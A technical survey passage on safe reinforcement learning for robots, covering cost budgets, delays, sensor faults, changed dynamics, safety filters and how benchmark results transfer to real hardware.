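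Defenders of budgets can reply that Safety Gym defines the costs but lets the designer choose the budget, so it need not be 25. A budget of zero leaves practically no room for breaches. In the two-route example, reducing the budget from 25 to zero lowers the best possible result by only half a goal.

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) sets the budget to zero for every constrained learner. The benchmark includes robot arms and drones, and its obstacles can be fixed hazards or "ghosts" that move towards the robot. All the learners build on TRPO, so the comparison with unconstrained TRPO is fairly direct. The table gives results with eight hazards, averaged over two seeds.

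| Task | TRPO return | TRPO cost | TRPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reach goals | 26.2 | 7.5 | 25.5 | 2.5 |
| Drone, reach goals | 19.6 | 1.7 | 17.5 | 1.0 |
| Ant, reach goals | 59.4 | 8.0 | 35.0 | 2.8 |
| Three-joint arm, reach goals | 19.9 | 23.9 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Point, push a ball | 11.3 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Ant, push a ball | 13.4 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

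TRPO-Lagrangian reduced the cost on all six tasks but never to zero. It lost 3 per cent of the return when Point had to reach goals and 91 per cent when the ant had to push a ball. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it is hard to avoid violations completely with current methods, even with a target of zero.

The choice of budget also affects whether an unconstrained agent counts as safe. On GUARD's cost scale, TRPO's cost was below 25 for all nine robots that had to reach goals among fixed hazards. All nine agents would therefore have counted as safe under a budget of 25, although none had learned anything about safety.

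Lagrangian methods have particular difficulty with a zero budget, because the penalty weight on cost falls only when the policy is under budget, which cannot happen when the budget is zero. Each breach during early exploration therefore raises the penalty for later ones, even after the robot has become more skilful. The penalty may eventually outweigh the reward, which could explain why some agents became so passive. A policy that always keeps some randomness adds to the problem, because it will occasionally drift into a nearby hazard.

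Ray and colleagues note that standard learners without a memory of past data have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. An agent that avoids hazards therefore gradually stops receiving the information that taught it to avoid them.

Correcting each action directly didn't reliably solve this. GUARD includes a safety layer that uses a linear forecast of cost to adjust unsafe actions. It kept the three-joint arm's cost to 0.5 but reduced the return from 19.9 to 4.2. With the ant, it reduced the return from 59.4 to 24.1 and raised the cost from 8.0 to 46.0. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the ant's complicated movement, which a linear forecast describes poorly.

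A budget of zero sometimes gives better results than this. When the three-joint arm had to reach goals among ghosts, CPO earned a reward of 114.9 at a cost of 15.2, compared with 94.7 at a cost of 35.7 for unconstrained TRPO. With only two seeds, this may be partly luck, but obeying a limit sometimes seems to improve a learner's behaviour. Gao and colleagues also tested MICE on Point's goal-reaching task with budgets of 0, 15 and 25, and report that it complied even with the budget of zero.

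Confirming that a policy has reached zero breaches takes far more testing than confirming an average of 25. If a policy has no breach in 20 test episodes, its chance of a breach could still be as high as 14 per cent per episode, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 episodes without a breach.

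## What delays, faults and changed dynamics do to trained agents

In most of the experiments so far, commands took effect at once, sensors worked, and the robot's body stayed the same from one episode to the next. The RWRL suite can remove these conditions one at a time or all together.

### How the suite adds each difficulty

A buffer between the agent and the simulator creates the delays. With an action delay of n steps, at step t the simulator carries out the action the agent chose at step t − n. With an observation delay, the agent sees the state from n steps ago, and a reward delay holds back the reward in the same way. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also use action delays to imitate a policy network that takes too long to compute each action. To imitate a computer that can't process every reading, they let the agent choose an action only every k steps and repeat that action in between.

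The suite simulates noise by adding a random number from a normal distribution to each action or reading. Sensors can also get stuck and keep reporting their last value, or drop out and report zero. The user sets the chance that a reading fails at each step and how long the fault lasts.

The suite makes any changes to the body between episodes. On the cart-pole, it can alter the pole's length or mass and the damping of the hinge or the rail. On other bodies, it can lengthen the thighs or shins, stiffen the joints or make the feet more slippery. Under a uniform schedule, it draws each new value at random from a fixed range. Under a cyclic one, the value drifts upwards and then jumps back to the bottom of the range, as might happen when a part wears and is then replaced. The suite can also add meaningless random numbers to the agent's observations.

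### Which difficulties hurt most singly

D4PG and DMPO, the two learners from the earlier tests, trained with one difficulty at a time. Delays to actions and observations were among the most harmful difficulties, and they reduced the return by similar amounts. Delays to rewards did much less damage because a learner can still credit a late reward to the right action, whereas a late action takes effect after the machine's state has changed. On most tasks the return fell noticeably only when rewards arrived about 100 steps late, although the humanoid's return fell at shorter delays.

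Sensor faults also cut the return substantially. When the faults were mild, stuck sensors, which repeat their last value, did less harm than dropped sensors, which read zero, even though both hide the same information. This is probably because the last value is usually close to the current one, while zero can be far from it. For example, the cosine of the pole's angle is 1 when the pole is upright, so a dropped reading of 0 would suggest that the pole is horizontal.

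Repeated actions reduced performance most in unstable systems. The quadruped was affected less than the cart-pole, even though it has 78 readings and 12 controls to the cart-pole's five and one. Adding meaningless readings barely affected the final return on three of the four tasks.

In many cases, a D4PG policy that had mastered the normal body failed completely when the body was altered after training. When the body changed throughout training, agents learned more slowly, and wider ranges of variation slowed them further.

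### The combined test

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues then applied all these difficulties at once, at three levels. The table gives the settings for the cart-pole. The other bodies have the same settings, except for the body part that is changed.

| Difficulty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action delay | 3 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps |
| Observation delay | 3 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps |
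| Reward delay | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
| Steps per chosen action | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Noise on actions and readings (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Stuck sensors: chance and duration | 1%, 1 step | 5%, 5 steps | 10%, 10 steps |
| Dropped sensors: chance and duration | 1%, 1 step | 5%, 5 steps | 10%, 10 steps |
| Pole length (normally 1.0) | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.5–2.3 |
| Meaningless readings | 10 | 20 | 50 |

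The agents trained with these difficulties in place from the start, so nothing took them by surprise at the end. D4PG's average returns were:

| Task | No difficulties | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, swing up | 859.63 | 482.32 | 175.47 | 108.2 |
| Walker, walk | 983.24 | 514.44 | 75.49 | 59.85 |
| Quadruped, walk | 998.71 | 787.73 | 268.01 | 280.75 |
| Humanoid, walk | 934.0 | 102.92 | 1.28 | 1.27 |

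DMPO did about as badly on the cart-pole, scoring 464.05 on the easy level. On the humanoid, its score fell from 788.49 to 1.33 at the first level. The quadruped's slightly higher score on "Hard" than on "Medium" means little because the standard deviations are above 120.

Learning from recorded data was even harder. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recorded episodes from partly trained policies on the easy level and trained two offline learners on them. Neither reached a reasonable return on the cart-pole or the walker, and only one learned anything useful on the quadruped. The humanoid policy was too poor to produce data worth recording.

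### Why mild difficulties become severe together

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that the agents still came close to their best return when each easy setting was applied alone. The easy level combines nine difficulties, because its remaining setting, choosing an action at every step, is normal. If each difficulty reduced the return by 6 per cent and the losses multiplied, an agent would keep 57 per cent. D4PG kept 56 per cent on the cart-pole, which small accumulated losses could explain. It kept only 11 per cent on the humanoid, where each difficulty would have to reduce the return by about 22 per cent. Either the difficulties made each other worse on the humanoid, or some of them weren't mild.

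*Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) explains that only the sum of the delays in observing, computing and acting matters for the agent's decisions. The total delay is therefore 6 steps at the easy level, 12 at the medium level and 18 at the hard level. The longest delay in the tests of single challenges was 20 steps.

An agent can in principle compensate for a known delay by remembering its recent actions. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) explains that a task with a delay of Δ steps becomes an ordinary MDP again if the state includes the last Δ actions. With a total delay of 6 steps, the state grows from 5 numbers to 11 for the cart-pole, and from 67 to 193 for the humanoid, because each of the humanoid's actions has 21 parts. D4PG and DMPO apparently had no record of past actions,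 since Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe their learner as naive and not designed for these difficulties.

Noise makes a delay harder to handle. Averaging four readings halves the noise, but the average is then one and a half steps older than the latest reading. A short pole adds to the problem because it falls faster. If all the weight is at the tip, a small lean from upright grows over a delay τ by a factor of roughly

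$$e^{\tau\sqrt{g/l}},$$

where l is the pole's length and g is gravity. For a 1-metre pole, the factor is 1.21 after 6 steps and 1.76 after 18. For a half-metre pole, which the hard level allows, it is 2.22 after 18 steps. By the time a correction takes effect, the lean has more than doubled.

The more sensors an agent has, the more likely it is that at least one reading is wrong. On the easy level, at least one of the cart-pole's five real readings is wrong on about 10 per cent of steps, compared with about 74 per cent for the humanoid. On the hard level, if a new fault can start only when the last one ends, each sensor is dropped about half the time and stuck about half the time. The quadruped has more sensors than the humanoid but kept 79 per cent of its return on the easy level, so a stable body can tolerate many faults.

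The humanoid's "Easy" settings also look much less mild than the label suggests. The paper gives the normal damping of its joints as 0.1 but the easy range as 0.6 to 0.8, so the joints would have six to eight times the normal damping in every episode. This may explain at least part of the humanoid's collapse.

The combined test leaves out the safety limits, so none of these figures measures safety. An agent with a lower return could breach the limits less often, if it leaves the cart at rest, or more often, if it keeps mistiming its pushes. The manual's example code for the easy level turns on logging of safety variables, so a researcher could probably count the breaches, but the paper doesn't report a count.

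### How much margin a delayed cart needs

The cart in the safety-layer example moves outwards at 2 metres per second, can brake at 10 m/s² and must start braking at 1.80 metres to stop by 2.0. With a 3-step delay at 0.01 seconds per step, it travels another 6 centimetres before the brake command takes effect, so the agent must order braking at 1.74 metres. The earlier stopping condition gains a term for the delay:

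$$x + v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le 2.0,$$

where x is the position, v the outward speed, τ the delay and b the strongest braking.

This assumes that the cart coasts during the delay. In the worst case, the agent has already sent commands to push outwards and can't cancel them. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) makes the same point about safety filters, which work like safety layers. A filter can't change commands already on their way, so the paper's guarantee has to assume that those commands are safe. The table shows the distance from the limit at which the agent must send the command to brake. The last column assumes that all pending commands accelerate the cart outwards at 10 m/s².

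| Total delay | Cart coasts | Pending commands push outwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| 3 steps | 26 cm | 33 cm |
| 6 steps (easy level) | 32 cm | 48 cm |
| 12 steps (medium level) | 44 cm | 82 cm |
| 18 steps (hard level) | 56 cm | 124 cm |

The agent needs still more room to allow for noise. If the easy level's noise of 0.1 applies to a position in metres, about a third of readings are off by more than 10 centimetres, which is farther than the cart travels during a 3-step delay.

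A common kind of filter uses a *control barrier function* h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives the basic condition as

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,h(x_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the full state at step k and λ is between 0 and 1. Let h be the cart's distance to the limit and λ = 0.05. The cart may then use up at most 5 per cent of the remaining distance in one step. At 2 metres per second it covers 2 centimetres per step, so it must begin to slow down 40 centimetres from the limit. With a 3-step delay, the action chosen now can't affect the next step at all. The filter has to predict where the cart will be when the action takes effect, and if the cart coasts, braking must start at 46 centimetres.

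Delays on real systems also vary. One remedy makes the delay constant by holding every action back until the longest possible delay has passed. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) calls this overly conservative. If the delay is usually one step but sometimes nine, the coasting cart always needs a margin of 38 centimetres, although 22 would usually be enough. The paper's method instead chooses the final action in a layer between agent and environment, once the actual delay is known.

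A good return under delay is poor evidence that a policy has enough margin. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) warns that delayed measurements and actions can cause overshoot and constraint breaches even when ordinary performance is acceptable. It recommends training that counts breaches under delay as costs, with run-time correction of actions as a last resort.

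### Keeping to a limit when the model is wrong

Changed dynamics can make an agent break a limit even without a delay or sensor fault. In 2020, Mankowitz and colleagues trained a constrained version of D4PG on ten tasks from the RWRL suite. The policies met their budgets on average with the normal body, but when the researchers altered it, returns generally fell and the overshoot (the average cost above the budget) rose.

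Their remedy is to plan for the worst of several possible bodies:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_R(\pi, p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_C(\pi, p) \le \beta.$$

Here p is one version of the dynamics, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of versions used in training, and β is the budget. The worst version for return need not be the worst for cost.

The agent acts only on the normal body. At every step, the simulator also calculates where the same action would have led on the altered bodies. When the learner updates its estimates, it uses the lowest predicted return and the highest predicted cost among these outcomes. The pole masses used in training were 0.1 (the normal value), 0.2 and 0.5. The researchers then tested the policy on nine other masses from 0.05 to 0.8.

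The main comparison covers six tasks with five seeds each. These are averages over the unseen bodies:

| What the learner plans for | D4PG return | D4PG overshoot | DMPO return | DMPO overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal body only | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Worst-case return | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Worst-case cost | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Worst-case return and cost | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

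Planning for the worst return raised DMPO's return by 15 per cent but left its overshoot unchanged, so a policy can become much more robust at its task without becoming safer. Planning for the worst cost reduced the overshoot by more than a third with both learners and also raised the return slightly. Planning for both the worst return and the worst cost gave the best result on every measure.

An overshoot of 0.10 is still large. It means 100 unsafe steps beyond the budget in a 1,000-step episode, and the budgets were generous. The method also requires someone to choose the altered bodies in advance, and the tests did not include delays or faulty sensors.

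On one walker task, Mankowitz and colleagues tracked the Lagrange multiplier, the weight that the learner gives to cost. In learners that did not plan for the worst cost, the multiplier soon fell to zero because the policy met the cost limit on the normal body. The same policies did badly at staying within the limit when the thigh length changed. Learners that planned for the worst cost kept giving weight to it but ended well below the limit, and the researchers suggest that such policies may be too conservative. A milder version, which averages the return over the training bodies instead of taking the worst, did nearly as well overall but did worse when the changes were large.

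### Limits and disturbances in safe-control-gym

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that combines limits with disturbances. It has a cart-pole and two simplified quadrotors, one that moves only up and down and one that moves in a vertical plane. The machine must hold a position or follow a path. Users can limit its state and commands, and add noise, sudden jolts or lasting shifts to commands and readings. They can also change masses and lengths or push the machine with an outside force.

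Unlike the RWRL suite, safe-control-gym gives a controller the equations of motion and the limits in symbolic form, so researchers can compare reinforcement learning with controllers that start with an approximate model. GP-MPC, which plans ahead and learns to correct its model, reached its best performance with a tenth or less of the data that PPO and SAC needed. It also reduced its breaches of the limits on the cart-pole with far fewer examples. After training, PPO with a safety layer kept to the limits about as well as GP-MPC, while PPO without the layer did worse.

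In one quadrotor test, the path deliberately ran outside the permitted area, so it was impossible to follow it fully and stay inside. GP-MPC stayed within the limits by compromising on how closely it followed the path. PPO with a safety layer had difficulty balancing the two goals.

In the tests with disturbances, protection against one problem did not always carry over to another. An agent trained against hostile pushes coped well with noisy commands but not with a different pole length. Training with random pole lengths made PPO more robust to changes in length. Controllers with a model handled wrong pole lengths better than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but noisy commands affected them at least as much. Yuan and colleagues report these results separately from the breaches, so even these figures don't show how disturbances affect safety.

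### Work on safety under changed dynamics since 2025

Mankowitz and colleagues used a primal-dual method for their worst-case problem. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, prove that strong duality can fail when the dynamics are uncertain, so such methods can lack a sound basis.

Their counterexample has two states. The agent earns 1 for each step in state A but must also spend some time in state B. Each attempt to move from A to B fails with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the agent always returns from B to A. For the reward, the worst case is that attempts often succeed. For the requirement, it is that they often fail. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a required discounted total of 0.1 in state B, the best policy tries to move 42 per cent of the time and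 guarantees a return of 1.727. The best price on the requirement gives 1.755, which no feasible policy can guarantee. At any price, always trying or never trying scores at least as well as the right mixture, so a learner that follows the price has no reason to settle there. (The paper's own numerical example requires a total of 1, though no policy can guarantee more than 0.22. The formulas still give a gap at levels that a policy can reach.)

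This also matters for the penalty method of Wolf and colleagues, whose guarantee assumes strong duality and so doesn't automatically extend to uncertain dynamics. Ma and colleagues don't use penalties. When the policy breaks a limit under the worst-case dynamics, their learner works on reducing that violation. Otherwise it works on increasing the return, and it stores the best feasible policy found so far. In a grid world where the floor becomes slippery only after training, it learned a long, safe route. A similar learner without worst-case planning took the shortest route, which risks breaking the limit once the agent can slip. The guarantee for Ma and colleagues' method leaves an error that grows with the range of possible dynamics.

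A more common approach is *domain randomization*, which trains a policy on many randomly altered simulators and averages the results. *SPiDR* shows why this can be unsafe. Suppose the policy has a cost of 20 on nine simulated carts and 70 on a tenth. The average is 25, which meets a budget of 25, but a real cart that behaves like the tenth would far exceed it. SPiDR therefore requires that an upper bound on the real cost, not just the simulated average, stay within the budget.

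Newer benchmarks can also disturb the safety signal. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks with disturbances to readings, actions and dynamics. Gu, Shi and colleagues trained two safe learners, CRPO and PCRPO, on a two-legged walker with noise in either the actions or the reported cost. CRPO deteriorated quickly, while PCRPO held up better and even did better with noise than without it. On a task without safety limits, noise hurt performance more when it appeared only after training. A policy trained and tested without disturbances is therefore likely to perform better in its benchmark than in use.

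*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that safety filters also have trouble with changed conditions. It corrects earlier versions of the paper, which had reported no breaches on a cart-pole. In the corrected evaluation, the filtered PPO agent broke the limit on about 14 per cent of steps. An earlier claim of 96.8 per cent fewer breaches on a quadrotor came from a test in which the path itself exceeded the speed limit 41 per cent of the time. The filter leaves a margin for errors in its model, and researchers can set that margin using data from one policy. With the margin fixed, it covered between 0.3 and 95 per cent of errors, depending on which trained policy was in control. The machine was the same, but learning had changed which states it visited, and this was enough to make the margin unreliable.

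A filter can also interfere with good behaviour. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studies two filters for small drones that must keep apart while their satellite positioning is unreliable. One overrides the policy's action whenever the distance and closing speed look unsafe over a single time step. It sometimes stepped in during harmless encounters and disrupted manoeuvres the policy had learned for resolving conflicts. The other leaves the actions alone and gives the policy a worst-case estimate of the other drones' positions, so that the policy chooses a cautious response. The paper attributes the first filter's problems partly to its hand-made safety rule, added only after training, and partly to the small set of actions available for corrections.

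## What tests on real machines add

A researcher who lengthens a simulated pole knows exactly what has changed, but nobody has a full list of the ways a physical robot differs from its simulator. A policy may therefore break its limits on the robot for reasons that no benchmark includes. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 trained policies under limits in simulation and then measured breaches on hardware. *SPiDR*, by Yarden As of ETH Zurich and others, tests a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) tests a humanoid, the Unitree H1. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a wheeled robot, the Clearpath Jackal, as it drives past obstacles.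 The table shows how each robot did with its safeguard in place.

| Robot | Limit | Hardware tests | In simulation | On the robot | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race car (*SPiDR*) | hitting tyres, leaving the arena | 5 runs per policy | within budget | within budget | extra cost where simulators differ |
| Go1 (*SPiDR*) | joint angles | 10 runs per policy | within budget | within budget | the same |
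| H1 (Muraccioli and colleagues) | joint angle, speed and torque; self-collision | about 1 minute per setting | 0 breaches per second | 0.80 breaches per second | training under limits, plus a filter |
| Jackal (He and colleagues) | distance to obstacles | 500 runs | 1.7% of runs collide | 8.0% of runs collide | limit on the costliest episodes |

### Penalising what simulators can't agree on

SPiDR starts from domain randomization, but at each training step it also passes the current state and action to n further simulators with different settings. It then measures how far apart their predictions of the next state are and adds this to the cost:

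$$\upsilon(s,a) = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(s_{1,j}, \dots, s_{n,j}), \qquad \tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\,\upsilon(s,a).$$

Here $s_{i,j}$ is the j-th number in the state that simulator i predicts, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The policy has to keep the total of $\tilde c$ within the budget. If two simulators predict cart positions of 1.9 and 2.1 after the same push, the variance is 0.01, and with λ = 50 the penalty adds 0.5 to $\tilde c$ for that step. On the simulated cart-pole, the predictions differ most when the pole is nearly upright and the motor pushes hard.

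The reason for the penalty is a bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(s,a)\big].$$

$C_{\text{sim}}$ is the average cost in the randomized simulators, D is the distance between the real and simulated distributions of the next state, and L limits how sharply future cost can change with the state. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the mismatch is 99L, so a small error at every step can add up to a large extra cost. Calculating D requires data from the real robot, so SPiDR uses the penalty λυ in its place. This works only if simulators that are wrong also differ from one another. If they all leave out the same effect, their predictions can agree and still be wrong, and the penalty stays small. The proof assumes a bound on this shared error.

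On the Go1, a step receives a cost of 1 if any joint goes beyond 75 per cent of its maximum angle in either direction. The margin is there because the legs can hit each other before any joint reaches its limit, which can cause falls or serious damage. The car has to reach a goal behind three tyres.

Policies from plain domain randomization kept within the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both robots. SPiDR's policies stayed within the budget on both, including with a second learning algorithm on the Go1. The extra caution didn't lower the car's return. Policies from plain domain randomization often overshot the goal, while SPiDR's slower ones did not.

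Two simpler remedies failed. Cutting the cost budget used in training, even to zero, reduced the cost on the real car but not by enough. A tighter budget adds the same caution everywhere, although the simulator may be wrong in only a few places. In simulation, widening the range of throttle settings used in training from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 also failed to keep the policies within the limit when they were tested on the more realistic car model.

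*SPiDR* tunes λ on the real robot, which qualifies the claim in its title of "zero-shot" safety, meaning safety on first contact with that robot. The procedure starts with a large λ and lowers it over successive hardware tests until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first test can be safe if λ is large enough, but an engineer who can't tolerate a single breach would have to keep λ large and accept a lower return.

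### Equal benchmark scores, unequal robots

The ETH group's code, lasgroup's *Safe Learning on Real Robots*, reimplements Safety Gym and the RWRL suite's safety tasks on a faster simulator. The same learning algorithm can train either in simulation or on a robot. *SPiDR* can therefore test its methods on four RWRL tasks, one Safety Gym task and a simulated race car before testing them on hardware. In each simulated case, the policy is trained under one set of dynamics and tested under another. For example, the cart-pole's length is fixed in training but varies by up to 0.25 in either direction in the test.

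These altered simulations correctly predicted that plain domain randomization would fail on real machines. It broke the limits on all six tasks and on both robots. The simulations were less reliable for RAMU, an earlier method that makes its estimates of future reward and cost more pessimistic but trains on a single simulator. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the RWRL tasks, but on the real Go1 it followed its commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial.

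The comparison shows that two methods with similar scores on RWRL tasks can perform very differently on a robot. RAMU's central idea may still be sound, since RAMU ran with its default settings and the researchers suspect that it failed because it trained without randomization.

RAMU's results on the simulated race car were an earlier warning, since it did much worse than SPiDR there. The policy learned on a simple car model that ignores the forces between the tyres and the ground, then had to drive a car whose model includes them. This changes more than a number such as the pole's length, and is probably closer to what happens on a real machine, where whole effects are missing from the simulator. But one such case is weak evidence, especially since the robot that fell had legs and the simulated car had wheels.

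### A humanoid that breaks its limits three times as often

The H1's policy learned to walk with a method called Constraints as Terminations. When the policy breaks a limit in training, the method may randomly end the episode, so the robot loses any further reward from that episode. Muraccioli and colleagues then added a filter that works like the safety layers in earlier tests and corrects the policy's commands 400 times a second.

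They counted breaches per second across all joints:

| Limit | Policy alone, simulation | Policy alone, robot | With filter, robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 0 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Torque | 3.14 | 8.97 | 0 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.14 | 10.04 | 0.80 |

Training under limits left some torque breaches even in simulation, and the rate nearly tripled on the robot. The filter eliminated the torque breaches but did little to reduce speed breaches, which the policy had not been trained to limit. A second version of the filter, designed to preserve the policy's accelerations instead of its torques, had 1.32 speed breaches per second, more than the policy alone. Each setting was tested for about a minute of walking, so these differences in speed breaches could be due to chance.

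The filter's rule for speed explains why it was perfect in simulation and imperfect on the robot. For a joint with speed $\dot q$ and speed limit $\dot q_{\max}$, the rule is

$$\ddot q \le k\,(\dot q_{\max} - \dot q),$$

where k sets how late the joint may leave its braking. A joint at its limit may not accelerate any further. If the real acceleration can differ from the predicted one by up to δ, however, the joint can exceed its limit by up to δ/k. In simulation δ is practically zero. The real H1's mass differed by more than 8 kg from the manufacturer's model, over 10 per cent of its weight, and the researchers could only partly correct this. The filter's estimate of outside forces also lags when a foot hits the ground.

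In a simulated stress test, how long a robot stayed up revealed little about whether it broke safety limits. The researchers ordered the robot to walk fast and ran 200 trials per controller. When trials ended at the first serious breach or fall, the policy alone lasted a median of 2.59 seconds, while the policy with the filter broke no limits and lasted about 3 seconds. When trials ended only at a fall or a time limit, the two lasted about equally long.

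Every filtered trial in that test ended in a fall. The filter enforces a list of limits that doesn't include staying upright.

The same filter also worked on a robot arm whose policy had learned without any limits. When the arm started from an unfamiliar pose, the policy alone drove a joint past its limit and triggered the arm's emergency shutdown. With the filter, the joint stayed within its limit. In ordinary reaching movements, the filter did not measurably change the arm's path.

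### Five hundred runs among obstacles

He and colleagues trained their policy on a simulated TurtleBot3, a different wheeled robot from the Jackal. Each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle has a cost of 1, and coming within 0.4 metres counts as a collision and ends the episode. The method limits the conditional value at risk, which here is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

The success rate fell from 98.3 per cent in simulation to 90.0 per cent on the Jackal, and the collision rate rose nearly fivefold to 8 per cent, or 40 collisions in 500 runs. The exact increase is uncertain because the simulated collision rate varied considerably between training runs. The researchers attribute the lower success rate to sensor noise and motor delays.

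They still conclude that the policy kept its safety margins, because another score, the *safety rate*, hardly changed (99.1 per cent in simulation and 99.2 per cent on the robot). To compute it, they take each state the robot passed through, work out which actions the policy might have chosen if its readings were slightly off, and check whether each of nine such actions would cause a collision before the next decision.

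The safety rate averages over states, and most states in a run that ends in a collision are harmless. On the Jackal, 91.0 per cent of the states in such runs passed the check, compared with 99.9 per cent in successful runs. Weighting the two by how often each kind of run occurred gives about 99.2 per cent. A robot can therefore crash in one run out of twelve and still have a safety rate above 99 per cent. The rate may help to compare policies, but the number of collisions is a better guide to the danger for people near the robot.

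The average cost was already misleading in simulation. A competing method called RCPO had a lower average cost than the researchers' own (1.17 against 1.52) but collided more than twice as often.

### Learning on the robot itself

All these policies had finished learning before they reached the robot. Learning on the robot is riskier because the policy changes while it is in control. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes an early attempt at Google to do this with a quadruped. A *recovery policy* takes over when the robot's body is too low or tilts too far. It returns control to the learning policy once an approximate model of the robot predicts that the coming states are safe.

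The robot learned two gaits without falling, one that saves energy and one with its feet close together. It fell four times while learning to balance on two legs, which it had already practised in simulation. For the energy-saving gait, use of the recovery policy dropped from 20 per cent to almost zero. For balancing, it was still 67.5 per cent at the end, down from 82.5 per cent. The researchers had adjusted the conditions for the recovery policy to take over beforehand, by running a random policy on the real robot.

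The ETH group's later method, SOOPER, replaces these hand-set conditions with an estimate of cost. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* gives the learning policy control at step t only while

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau + \gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

The sum is the discounted cost so far, d is the budget, and Q is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the car takes the proposed action and a cautious policy then takes over. With a budget of 25 and a cost so far of 10, the learner may proceed if the discounted estimate is 12, but the cautious policy takes control if it is 16.

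The researchers ran this on a real race car that receives 60 commands a second, with delays in its motors and position measurements. Over five repetitions, the average cost stayed within the budget throughout learning, and the final policy earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious one. They got a similar result when the cautious policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving instead of a simulator.

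The guarantee requires a cautious policy that is already safe on the real car, so part of the problem must be solved earlier. In simulated tests, the researchers trained that policy with SPiDR. SOOPER also limits expected cost, which allows some breaches. In October 2025, *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* stated that nobody had yet guaranteed near-zero breaches, especially during learning. SOOPER's theorem comes closer to such a guarantee but doesn't provide it.

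### What benchmarks take for granted

A benchmark measures only the safety limits its designers specified, and tests on real machines can reveal limits they missed. In *Dex-One2Many* (2026), which teaches a robot hand from a single human demonstration, the simulated hand could touch the table without harm. On the real robot, the same contact could detach the coupler that joins the hand to the arm. The simulator did not model this detachment, so a policy could have a perfect safety score in simulation and still damage the robot. Randomizing weights or friction would not have revealed the problem, because the coupler could not detach in any version of the simulator.

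The researchers' remedy uses a separate layer to translate the hand movements chosen by the policy into joint movements within stated limits. When an engineer discovers a new danger, they can add a limit to this layer or lower the permitted joint speeds without retraining the policy. This helps only after somebody has noticed the danger. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had warned that operators often leave their limits unstated, and a simulator's designers can just as easily be unaware of them.

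A simulator can also compute the cost from the exact state, but on a robot the cost depends on sensors. *SPiDR* limited the Go1's joint angles because the robot measures them accurately, although the aim was to prevent the legs from colliding and the robot from falling. For the race car, the researchers estimated speed from positions measured by a motion-capture system. Because the collision cost depends on kinetic energy, overestimating the speed by 10 per cent raises the cost by 21 per cent.

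Contact forces are even harder to measure. The H1 has no force sensors, so Muraccioli and colleagues had to estimate the force on each foot from the torque at the knee. The RWRL suite's limits on how hard a humanoid's head or feet may hit something would be difficult to check on such a robot.

A simulator resets automatically after each episode, but a real robot has to be physically returned to a starting state. Google's quadruped walked back to its starting position by itself, which works only if the robot can still walk. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI coding agents improve the policies of real robots. Crossing a safety limit counts as a failed attempt and triggers an automated reset, and the limits keep the robot in a region from which a reset is possible. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* lists learning from one continuous run, without resets, as an open problem.

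Most of the learners in earlier sections also needed many examples of breaches before they could avoid them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues pointed out that operating logs contain few breaches. On hardware, a breach may also end the experiment. Muraccioli and colleagues ran their stress tests only in simulation because of the risk to the robot. Hardware evidence is therefore likely to be scarcest for the most damaging breaches.

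### Success rates and breach counts

Robot researchers commonly report a success rate, which can leave out safety or combine it with other outcomes. *ENPIRE* counts a run as a failure whether the robot crosses a limit or merely fails to insert a pin, so two robots with 90 per cent success could have very different safety records. He and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting success and collisions separately, which shows that about 2 per cent of the Jackal's runs ended in neither.

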